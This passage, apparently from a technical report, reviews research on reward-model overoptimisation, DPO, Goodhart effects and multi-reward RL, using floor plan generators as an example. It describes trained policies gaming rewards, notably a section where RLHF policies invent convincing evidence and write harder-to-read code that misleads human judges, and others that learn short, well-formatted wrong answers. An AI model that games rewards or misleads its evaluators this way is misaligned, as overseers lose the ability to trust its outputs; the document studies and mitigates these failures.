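These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten draws by proxy reward was "A sponge", with a reference score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a reply about a tornado, which raised the proxy reward from 0.23 to 0.90 but had a reference score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a reply about potholes, which had the highest reference score, 0.55. A few example plans from a generator would be equally unreliable evidence of a decline.

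### Working out the peak

The reference score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*$$

The table works out both peaks for invented values of the constants.

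| | Best-of-n, α = 1, β = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, α = 1, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ at the peak | 2.5 | 4.48 |
| KL at the peak (nats) | 6.25 | 20.1 |
| Reference score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost (nats) | 25 | 148 |

With these values, the gain from best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 draws and would disappear only at about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each further training step can move the policy further from its starting point.

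The formulas also imply that, whatever their constants, stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor. Stopping at half the peak's KL divergence keeps 91 per cent of the maximum gain under best-of-n and 95 per cent under reinforcement learning. Stopping at twice the peak's KL divergence keeps 83 and 92 per cent. At four times, none of the maximum gain remains under best-of-n and 61 per cent remains under reinforcement learning.

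In the experiments the proxy reward kept climbing past the peak, roughly in proportion to $d$.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models delayed the decline. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for all reward model sizes, while $\beta$ fell steadily as the reward model grew. Small changes in $\beta$ matter a lot because the KL divergence at the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. In the example above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.35 raises the KL divergence at the peak from 20 to 41 nats and the peak score from 1.79 to 2.24.

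The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher reference score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Because only two sizes were tested, this is weak evidence about today's much larger models. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may not hold for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

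The KL penalty stopped the policy from moving as far from its starting point, but at any given KL divergence the reference score was no better than without the penalty. The penalty therefore had much the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers suspect that this result depends on their training settings.

Training reward models on more comparisons gave higher reference scores and less overoptimisation, but no simple formula described the relationship. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on 8,000 different ones did. The researchers note that some of their other, internal results contradict the finding that this threshold is the same for every model size.

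The distinction between new and repeated data matters for architecture because researchers can turn a thousand rated plans into almost half a million pairs without collecting any more ratings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose the missing formula for data. Their theory treats the quality of each possible output as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the limit on KL divergence and $p$ the share of outputs relevant to a given prompt, the mean gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy satisfies

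$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The first limit, $\sqrt{2K}$, matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curve, where the gain grows roughly with $d$. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs, and the best of that many normal draws can be expected to lie only a limited distance above average. With $\sigma = p = 1$, the ceiling is 4.45 for 10,000 comparisons and 4.94 for 100,000, so ten times as much data raises it by 11 per cent.

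To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to produce both the labels and the reference scores. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest reference score that each reached with best-of-n. For the smallest model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in $M$ explained only 57.1 per cent. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that returns diminish quickly. The growth stayed slow when random noise reversed a third of the labels. That is encouraging for fields where experts often disagree, although real experts may share biases that random noise does not imitate.

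The theory explains why true quality reaches a ceiling but not why it can decline. It assumes that the proxy reward is the best possible estimate of quality from the available comparisons. Raising such an estimate raises true quality by the same amount on average, so the theory does not cover reward models whose optimisation makes outputs worse. The experiments also stopped at 8,192 draws, or about 8 nats, and used no human judges or trained policy.

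A third test used two learned models and no fixed reference. Lambert describes how Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of preferences in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in the first model's score no longer raised the second's. Both models had learned from the same kind of data, so they probably shared some errors, and people might have noticed a problem sooner.

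### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, which *OptiScene* and *RenoLayout* used for interiors and renovation plans, has no separate reward model to exploit. It takes the exponential formula for the ideal policy $\pi^*$ and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every output to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two of them. Putting this reward into the usual loss gives

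$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}|x)}\right)\right]$$

where $y^{+}$ is the preferred output and $y^{-}$ the rejected one. The policy now learns directly from the comparisons, and $\beta$ is once more the price of moving away from the starting policy.

The same rise and fall appears anyway. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained policies of three sizes on the Reddit summaries with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same difference. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each. GPT-4 judged how often the policy's summary beat the human-written one.

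As the policies moved further from their starting point, this win rate first rose and then fell. When the KL limit was loose, the best policy often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest policies, with one billion parameters, deteriorated almost immediately. Policies trained with IPO declined least, and the largest of them showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate more strongly than they support the formula's logarithmic term.

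Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the loss, which depends only on the difference between two outputs that someone has compared. The probabilities of both can therefore fall, as long as the rejected one falls faster, and the probability they lose goes to outputs that nobody has judged. The preferred summaries did become less likely during training. As this happened, the win rate improved at first, but beyond a certain point it got worse.

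Among policies of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the policy ranked correctly had a clear relationship with the win rate, so these training statistics didn't help in choosing when to stop. An architecture firm using DPO would have to look at the generated plans to decide.

### When a KL penalty cannot contain the error

A KL penalty is based on the assumption that a policy close to its starting point cannot gain much from errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this fails if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$. The policy can then gain a lot of reward from rare, very large errors while staying close to its starting point.

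Suppose the chance that the starting policy's output gets a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A new policy raises the total probability of these outputs to $1/t$ and otherwise stays the same. Its mean reward goes up by at least about one point, because outputs worth more than $t$ now appear $1/t$ of the time. The cost in KL divergence is at most

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1/t}{1/t^3} = \frac{2\log t}{t}$$

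which is 0.09 nats for $t = 100$ and 0.002 nats for $t = 10{,}000$. Raising the probability to $10/t$ instead, with $t = 10{,}000$, buys at least ten points for 0.02 nats. By going further into the tail, a policy can earn any reward it likes for almost no KL divergence.

If the extreme rewards are pure error and true quality is light-tailed, such a small change to the policy makes the proxy reward enormous but leaves mean quality about where it started. Kwa and colleagues prove that policies like this exist, but not that training will find them. They think an ordinary run with a KL penalty would more likely produce a different kind of policy.

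They also prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes mean quality grow without bound.

The two open reward models they examined seem to be safe in this respect. The models' scores for tens of thousands of texts had mostly light tails. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would raise its mean reward by only about 0.03, while its KL divergence from the original policy would exceed 13 nats. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so a more extreme score may still exist.

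Heavy tails are also easy to rule out for a reward based on expert ratings. A scorer limited to scores from 1 to 10 cannot produce extreme values, and neither can the learned part of FLOORA's reward. But limiting the range prevents only one kind of failure. In the example with three plans, expert quality still collapsed even though every score was between 1 and 10.

That collapse happened because error and quality were not independent: the one badly overrated plan was also the worst. Kwa and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. They also show that an unbiased reward is not enough. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from average, but for the ordinary ones in between it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Selecting for very high rewards then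 picks ordinary outputs with lucky errors, because these are far more common than outputs good enough to earn such a reward honestly. The quality of the selected outputs can never settle above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, since the better of the ordinary outputs need less luck.)

For floor plans, the reward model's errors seem unlikely to be independent of a layout's quality. Architects have rated few very strange layouts, so the errors are probably largest there, and strange layouts are often bad.

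### When training misleads the judges

All of this assumes that the final judge can recognise quality. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested human judgement under time limits, on tasks where the right answer was known independently. In one task, a policy answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. Thirty-five people with experience of such reading tasks had three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check a program, and could run it on their own test cases.

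The researchers trained the question-answering policy against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. They rewarded the programming policy for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, without using a learned reward model. This reward imitated how the students checked programs in a pilot study.

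Training raised people's approval in all three cases, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but hardly changed how often the outputs were correct. The table shows how often the judges accepted a wrong answer or program, counting only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | 41.0 | 65.1 |
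| Questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

This is reward hacking in the wider sense, not overoptimisation, because correctness stayed roughly level instead of falling. It is arguably worse than overoptimisation for anyone who checks a policy with human ratings, because those ratings went up.

Careless judging doesn't explain the result, because the judges didn't know which policy had produced an output and spent at least as long on the trained policy's outputs as on the others. The trained question-answering policy invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer separate functions. The students therefore relied more on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed all of them.

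The simple tests' results correlated with the students' judgements at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one student and another. Actual correctness correlated with the students' judgements at only 0.49. The reward thus reflected the students' judgements, including their tendency to miss some errors. A reward model that matches architects as closely as they match each other could likewise fail to penalise the faults that architects tend to miss.

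When Wen and colleagues trained policies on actual correctness instead, the outputs did become more accurate, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. Floor plan generators can be trained this way only on qualities that a program can verify, such as whether every room has a door. The study did not include judges with more time or greater expertise, so its results don't show how easily a trained generator would mislead an experienced architect who studies each plan at length.

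## What happens when several scores are optimised together

When a single learned model scores floor plans, a bad plan can score well if that model overrates it. If separate models score function, circulation and daylight, a bad plan would seem to need all three to overrate it. Suppose each model badly overrates 2 per cent of poor plans. If their errors are independent, all three will badly overrate only about 8 poor plans in a million.

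Scorers rarely err independently, though. Scores built on one shared network can all miss the same flaw, and the proportion of poor plans that fool all three could then be close to 2 per cent. Adding more scores has limited value. If each score's error has variance 1 and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error in the mean of $K$ scores has variance

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\rho}{K}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ this is 0.67 for three scores, and it never falls below 0.5.

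If the reward is a weighted sum, a poor plan can get a high reward without being overrated on every quality, because a high score for function can offset a low one for daylight. However the scores are combined, optimisation can still worsen a quality that nobody rated.

Image generation provides some evidence that adding a second score helps for a while. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), generators trained only on GenEval, an automatic check of whether an image matches its prompt, often produced the requested objects with simplified or missing backgrounds. Adding the human-preference score HPS gave richer scenes and delayed this exploitation of the reward, a comparison the paper supports with example images. Shortcuts could still become dominant in a long training run, so the paper recommends stopping early. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward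 Alignment* (2026) suggests that the scorers that predict human preferences worst are also the easiest to exploit. If so, adding a weak scorer could give the policy a new shortcut.

### Objectives that leave out a quality

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed what happens when every score is accurate but some qualities have no score. In their model, the state of the world $s$ has $L$ attributes that people care about, and utility $U$ rises with each of them. A resource constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits how high the attributes can all be at once. The optimiser receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

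Their example is a system that recommends online content, whose four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The same numbers can describe a floor plan if architects rate its function and circulation but nobody rates its daylight or storage. Suppose none of these qualities can go below zero, and the first plan is bright and spacious but awkward to use.

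| Stage | Function and circulation, each | Daylight and storage, each | Proxy reward | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best plan | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimisation | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy reward | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Because the qualities are squared, each gain in a quality uses more of the budget the more of it a plan already has. At the start, giving up a little daylight frees enough of the budget to gain about seven times as much function. When all four qualities reach 5, the gain in function only equals the loss of daylight, and after that each gain requires a larger loss. The plan then gets worse, even though both ratings are accurate throughout.

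Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Their main theorem says that, for any incomplete proxy, utility can end up below any level one cares to name. This requires three conditions:

- The optimiser pushes the proxy all the way to its highest attainable value, or upwards without limit if there is none.
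- The feasible states with at least a given utility form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The second condition is both necessary and sufficient for the general result. The third matters for buildings because daylight cannot fall below zero, so the loss in the example stops at a total of 14.14. A KL penalty or early stopping also prevents real training from optimising completely. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) recorded similar doubts about how far the results apply to current systems. The theorem is more convincing as a warning about the direction of change. If daylight competes with rated qualities for floor area, strong optimisation will tend to sacrifice daylight.

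One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the plan in the example could not improve, because it already uses the whole budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore combine this restriction with a proxy that people keep changing. At each step, the proxy covers the attribute where an extra unit of budget would add the most utility and the one where it would add the least, while the others stay fixed. In the example, the first step could trade daylight for function until both reach 5, and the second could do the same with storage and circulation, which would bring the plan to the best possible total of 20.

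The procedure provably reaches the optimum if utility is concave and the constraint is convex. For a floor plan generator, architects would have to say between training rounds what the current plans lack most, even if the original rating form left it out.

### Finding the useful limit of each score

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) report what they believe was the first study of overoptimisation with a composite reward, which combines several scores. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to supply the next line of a conversation, and used two scores. METEOR measured how closely the model's wording matched the original line, allowing for synonyms. The other score used a classifier to check whether the model's line and the original had the same intent, such as asking a question.

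The final measure of quality was the average of six other automatic metrics, three for overlap with the original wording and three for the length and variety of the text. No people rated the replies. The researchers looked for a measure that would eventually decline as the two scores were optimised, so the experiment does not show how often such declines occur. It is more informative about where they begin and how to prevent them.

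Moskovitz and colleagues located each decline by training policies on one score at a time without a KL penalty. They plotted the evaluation score against the training score and used "proxy point" to mean the training score at which the evaluation score was highest. They then fitted a surface to the combined data from both sets of runs to predict the evaluation score from the two training scores together. The surface peaked at 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, which differed from the pair of proxy points they had found separately.

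They attribute the difference to correlation between the scores. Suppose quality is highest when scores A and B are both 3, and falls with the squared distance from that point. A run that optimises only A starts with both scores at zero and raises B by half a point for every point of A. Quality in that run peaks when A is 3.6, because until then the gain from raising B outweighs the loss from pushing A past 3. A run that optimises only B might likewise peak when B is 3.6. An engineer who then optimised both scores together, with 3.6 as the limit for each, would overshoot on both.

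The study had only one pair of scores, so it could not test this explanation by varying the correlation. The peak of the surface was also a prediction, and none of the runs had reached it. But limits taken from the surface worked better in later training than limits found separately.

Since scores can reach their limits at different times, no single stopping point may suit all of them. Moskovitz and colleagues used constrained reinforcement learning to hold each one at its own limit $\theta_i$. Their best version looks for the policy closest to the starting policy that meets every limit:

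$$\min_{\pi}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_i(x,y)\big] = \theta_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

Each score has a weight $\xi_i$ that training adjusts after comparing the current mean score $\bar r_i$ with its limit:

$$\xi_i \leftarrow \xi_i + \eta\,(\theta_i - \bar r_i)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. While a score is below its limit, its weight rises, and training puts more emphasis on improving it. If the score passes the limit, the weight falls and can become negative, in which case training lowers the score. Another function keeps the weights used in training between −1 and 1.

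This method achieved a higher evaluation score than ordinary PPO with fixed weights and remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. But it depends on accurate limits. Quality levelled off early when the limits were 10 per cent too low, and results were also worse when they were 10 per cent too high, because the policy optimised both scores past their useful range.

Finding the limits requires a trusted evaluation score. The researchers also developed a version that searches for the limits within one training run, but it still needs that score repeatedly. For floor plans, architects would have to provide another round of ratings each time. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the method to a learned reward model, using another model as the reference score and choosing the most conservative limit from several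 attempts. It used only one reward, so it provides no further evidence about combining rewards.

### When easy scores crowd out a hard one

In the constrained experiment, each score became misleading after a certain point. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that a total can be misleading even when every score in it still measures something useful.

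They trained language models on 10,000 maths problems with three equally weighted rewards, each between 0 and 1. An answer checker gave the accuracy reward, and the format reward required separate blocks for the reasoning and the answer. The length reward stayed at 1 up to 2,800 tokens and then fell to 0 at 3,000, where generation stopped. The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It draws several answers to the same problem, here eight, and converts each total reward $R_j$ into an advantage relative to the group:

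$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely, and in one run the policy learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. Between steps 35 and 40, the mean total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The rest of the total, which came from format and length, rose from 1.187 to 1.883, close to its maximum of 2.

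An answer that runs out of space loses the format and length points, while a correct answer earns only one point. Long reasoning therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than twice the chance of running out of space.

Accuracy is also harder to recover once wrong answers become common. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, accuracy doesn't contribute to the differences between their total scores, so the policy learns nothing about accuracy from that group. If every answer had the same chance of being correct, all eight would be wrong in about 9 per cent of groups at an accuracy of 0.258, but in 47 per cent at 0.090.

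Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), changes the weights during training. For each reward, it tracks the recent mean $\mu_i$, the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in the mean $\Delta_i$. It then computes three factors, where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means and $\text{softplus}(z) = \log(1+e^z)$:

$$S_i = \text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big), \qquad V_i = 1 + \lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i + \epsilon}, \qquad P_i = \text{softplus}(-k_p \Delta_i)$$

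The constants $k_s$, $\lambda$ and $k_p$ set the strength of each factor, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. $S_i$ is large for a reward that lags behind the others, $V_i$ for one that varies a lot, and $P_i$ for one that has stopped improving or is getting worse. AMRP multiplies the three factors for each reward and rescales the products so that the weights average 1.

Suppose accuracy has a mean of 0.10 while format and length each have a mean of 0.95, all three behave like yes/no scores, and none is changing. With the settings used for maths ($k_s = k_p = 5$ and $\lambda = 1$), the weights become about 2.87 for accuracy and 0.07 each for format and length. A short, well-formatted wrong answer gets a reward of 0.13 instead of 2.

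The table gives average scores out of 100 on three sets of maths problems. An answer checker scored accuracy, and fixed rules scored format and length.

| Base model and training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |
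| DeepSeek-Math-7B, untrained | 8.5 | 19.9 | 68.5 | 32.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, equal weights | 15.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, AMRP | 18.6 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 71.0 |

Training with equal weights reduced Qwen's accuracy by a third, yet the resulting policy has a higher plain mean of the three scores than the AMRP policy. An evaluation that reported only the mean would not have shown the failure.

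Equal weights did not always reduce accuracy so much. DeepSeek-Math's accuracy rose under the same rewards. When Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen with PPO instead of GRPO, equal weights left its accuracy at 54.3, slightly below the untrained model's 55.9. The collapse therefore depended on the base model and the algorithm as well as on the equal weighting. Some of AMRP's advantage may also be due to luck or tuning. The main results come from single runs, and AMRP's accuracy ranged from 54.5 to 60.7 across the settings the researchers tried, so its weakest setting was below the untrained model.

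The same imbalance appeared in answers that had to cite sources. On questions from the ELI5 dataset, weighting the scores equally raised Llama 3.1 8B's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness from 21.7 to 14.8, according to automatic metrics. In one case, a trained model cited the document that named the person in question, Rob Davies, but described a government department without naming him.

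In a third experiment, helpfulness, correctness and coherence all rose when weighted equally, and AMRP added little. These scores came from ArmoRM and were highly correlated. Architects' ratings of function and circulation may behave more like these scores than like accuracy and format, which would make a collapse less likely. But ArmoRM also supplied the training reward, so the increases do not show that people would have preferred the answers.

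AMRP treats a low or variable score as a sign that the policy needs more training on that dimension. With expert ratings, however, a score can also be low because the judges are strict, or variable because the reward model is noisy, and AMRP will then give extra weight to an unreliable signal. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not check whether the rewards are valid.

### Giving one score priority

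Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that adjusting weights is the wrong kind of remedy. They start from how reliably a policy can earn each reward. Suppose an answer earns one point for being correct and one for being short. A guessing strategy always gives short answers and is correct 10 per cent of the time. A reasoning strategy is correct 91 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent of its answers are short, all of them correct. Guessing therefore earns more on average, 1.10 points compared with 1.01.

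Li and colleagues prove that an idealised form of GRPO converges to the guessing strategy in a model like this, even if the policy starts out mostly reasoning. The result covers every rule for combining the two rewards that treats them alike and gives credit for earning only one. Taking the minimum gives no such credit, so the theorem does not cover it. But the minimum would not solve the problem here, because both strategies earn both points 10 per cent of the time and would therefore score equally.

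Their remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. In the example, guessing then averages 0.20 points and reasoning still averages 1.01. To choose which reward acts as the gate, the method briefly trains the policy on each reward alone and picks the one that changes the policy least, on the assumption that an easily exploited reward will cause a large shift towards a shortcut. This procedure chose correctness in every setting tested, but it might also choose a noisy reward that teaches the policy nothing, since such a reward could change the policy very little.

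The experiments covered maths and programming, and the main measure was correctness, not human ratings. Qwen3-4B solved 22.0 per cent of problems within four attempts when training added the rewards for correctness and brevity together, and 58.1 per cent when it used the gate. Its answers were also 44 per cent shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. Giving brevity a smaller weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another.

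These failures were more severe than some of Yuan and colleagues' results, perhaps because the rewards conflicted more directly. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an answer earned the brevity point only if it was under 200 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, whereas Yuan and colleagues allowed 2,800.

A floor plan generator could use a gate for clear requirements, for example by giving credit for good circulation only if every room can be reached. Gating one expert rating on another would be harder, because someone would have to decide which circulation score counts as a pass.

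### When some scores fall as the total rises

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found a less obvious imbalance in rubric-based rewards. A rubric lists weighted criteria for an answer, a verifier model decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight that those criteria carry. They trained Qwen3-4B on 6,400 chat prompts with GPT-4.1 mini as the verifier. The reward kept rising, but the win rate on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark with a model judge, peaked at 70.8 per cent and averaged 67.4 per cent late in training, still above the untrained model's 61.8 per cent.

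To find out what had changed, the researchers grouped the criteria into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety. The score for communication style levelled off while the total rose. After they removed the overlap between dimensions, communication style and factual reliability both trended downward relative to what the other dimensions would predict, though the original scores did not necessarily fall. The score on criteria for conciseness did fall steadily, and average answer length grew from 3,744 to 5,180 between steps 400 and 600.

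Xia and colleagues identify two causes. Some dimensions have more criteria or heavier weights, so improving them raises the total score more. Each prompt's rubric also covers only two to five dimensions, so it can omit qualities that matter.

For the imbalance, they propose Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), in which answers to the same prompt compete within each dimension:

1. Score each answer separately on every dimension in the rubric.
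2. Subtract the group's mean from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation.
3. Average the results across the dimensions with equal weights.
4. Standardise these averages within the group and use them as the advantages in GRPO.

The table applies the first three steps to three invented answers. Instruction following has 90 per cent of the rubric's weight and communication style 10 per cent.

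| Answer | Instruction following | Communication style | Ordinary rubric total | FRDA average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | −0.15 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.69 |

The ordinary total favours A despite its poor style. FRDA favours B, which is nearly as good at following instructions and much better written.

FRDA raised the late Arena-Hard average from 67.4 to 72.5 and the late score on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge, from 40.7 to 49.7. The gain on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, was only 1.9 points, and the medical rubrics were already the most balanced. The final scores all came from benchmarks, and the study collected no new human ratings.

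The rubric total rose just as fast under FRDA, so slower training does not explain the improvement. But the Arena-Hard score still slipped from its peak of 74.3, and answers also grew longer, from 3,279 to 4,496.

The standardisation in step 2 was essential. When the researchers averaged the raw dimension scores with equal weights, the late result was 2.7 points worse than with the ordinary rubric total. They suggest this happened because dimensions with widely spread scores dominated. But standardising also enlarges small differences, even when they are unimportant. If eight floor plans have almost the same daylight, random errors in their daylight scores will influence training as much as real differences in circulation.

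Xia and colleagues' second remedy, Residual Semantic Dimension Completion (RSDC), looks for the missing qualities in an overall preference score. It takes this score from a separate reward model, predicts it from the rubric dimensions, and keeps only the part that they cannot explain. With a single rubric dimension, if $a$ and $p$ are an answer's standardised rubric and preference scores and $\rho$ is their correlation, the remainder is

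$$u = \frac{p - \rho a}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

The method treats $u$ as an additional dimension and also removes the overlap between the rubric dimensions before averaging. Suppose $\rho = 0.8$ and an answer is two standard deviations above average on the rubric but only one above average on preference. The rubric predicts a preference score of 1.6, so the remainder is $-0.6/0.6 = -1$. The answer loses credit because it is less appealing than its rubric score predicts, as one would expect of an answer that exploits the rubric.

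On Arena-Hard, the late averages were 67.4 for the rubric alone, 77.1 for the preference score alone, 78.1 for their sum and 79.6 for RSDC. Most of the improvement over the rubric alone therefore came from the overall preference score, which by itself did much better than the rubric's separate criteria. But Arena-Hard also measures overall preference, so this comparison favours the preference score. The researchers tested RSDC only on chat because suitable preference models for science and medicine were not readily available.

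The remainder also contains the preference model's mistakes. If that model scores long answers higher and the rubric does not explain the difference, RSDC will treat length as a quality missing from the rubric.

Yin and colleagues' floor plan ratings would allow a similar calculation. The part of the overall score that functionality and flow cannot predict might reflect daylight or storage. But the more strongly the ratings correlate, the less reliable this remainder becomes. At a correlation of 0.95, the formula magnifies any error in the overall score about 3.2 times.

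## What happens when expert criteria become a checklist reward

Rubric-based rewards, which Xia and colleagues used for chat, score an output against a weighted checklist. The rubric for an apartment might include a storage cupboard, a kitchen beside the dining area and a window in every bedroom. Most of the evidence on these rewards comes from medicine and science.

### From criteria to a score

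Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, negative if it describes a fault, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the verifier decides that the criterion applies to the output and 0 if not. Mahmoud and colleagues define the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An output therefore earns credit for each desired property it has and each fault it avoids, and the result lies between 0 and 1.

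Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of a medical benchmark, gives the example of a woman with diabetes who asks about starting insulin and mentions that she is afraid of needles. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for advice on safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation.

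An answer that leaves out the monitoring advice but is otherwise perfect scores 25/32, or 0.78, under the formula above. A complete answer with an invented clinical fact scores 24/32, or 0.75, so the formula penalises the two failings almost equally.

### Physicians' criteria and model judges

OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries. It contains 5,000 simulated health conversations and, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 48,562 distinct criteria. Physicians wrote the criteria, but a model decides whether an answer meets them. About 39 per cent of the criteria concern completeness, 33 per cent accuracy and 8 per cent communication quality.

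Experts' own answers do badly on this checklist. Physicians working without AI scored 0.13, while those who could use models from April 2025 scored 0.48, about the same as the models alone. The physicians without AI may have scored lower because they wrote shorter answers that covered fewer points. Either way, a high score doesn't mean that an answer resembles what a good doctor would write.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. HealthBench's developers found that a model judge agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, between 55 and 75 per cent of the time.

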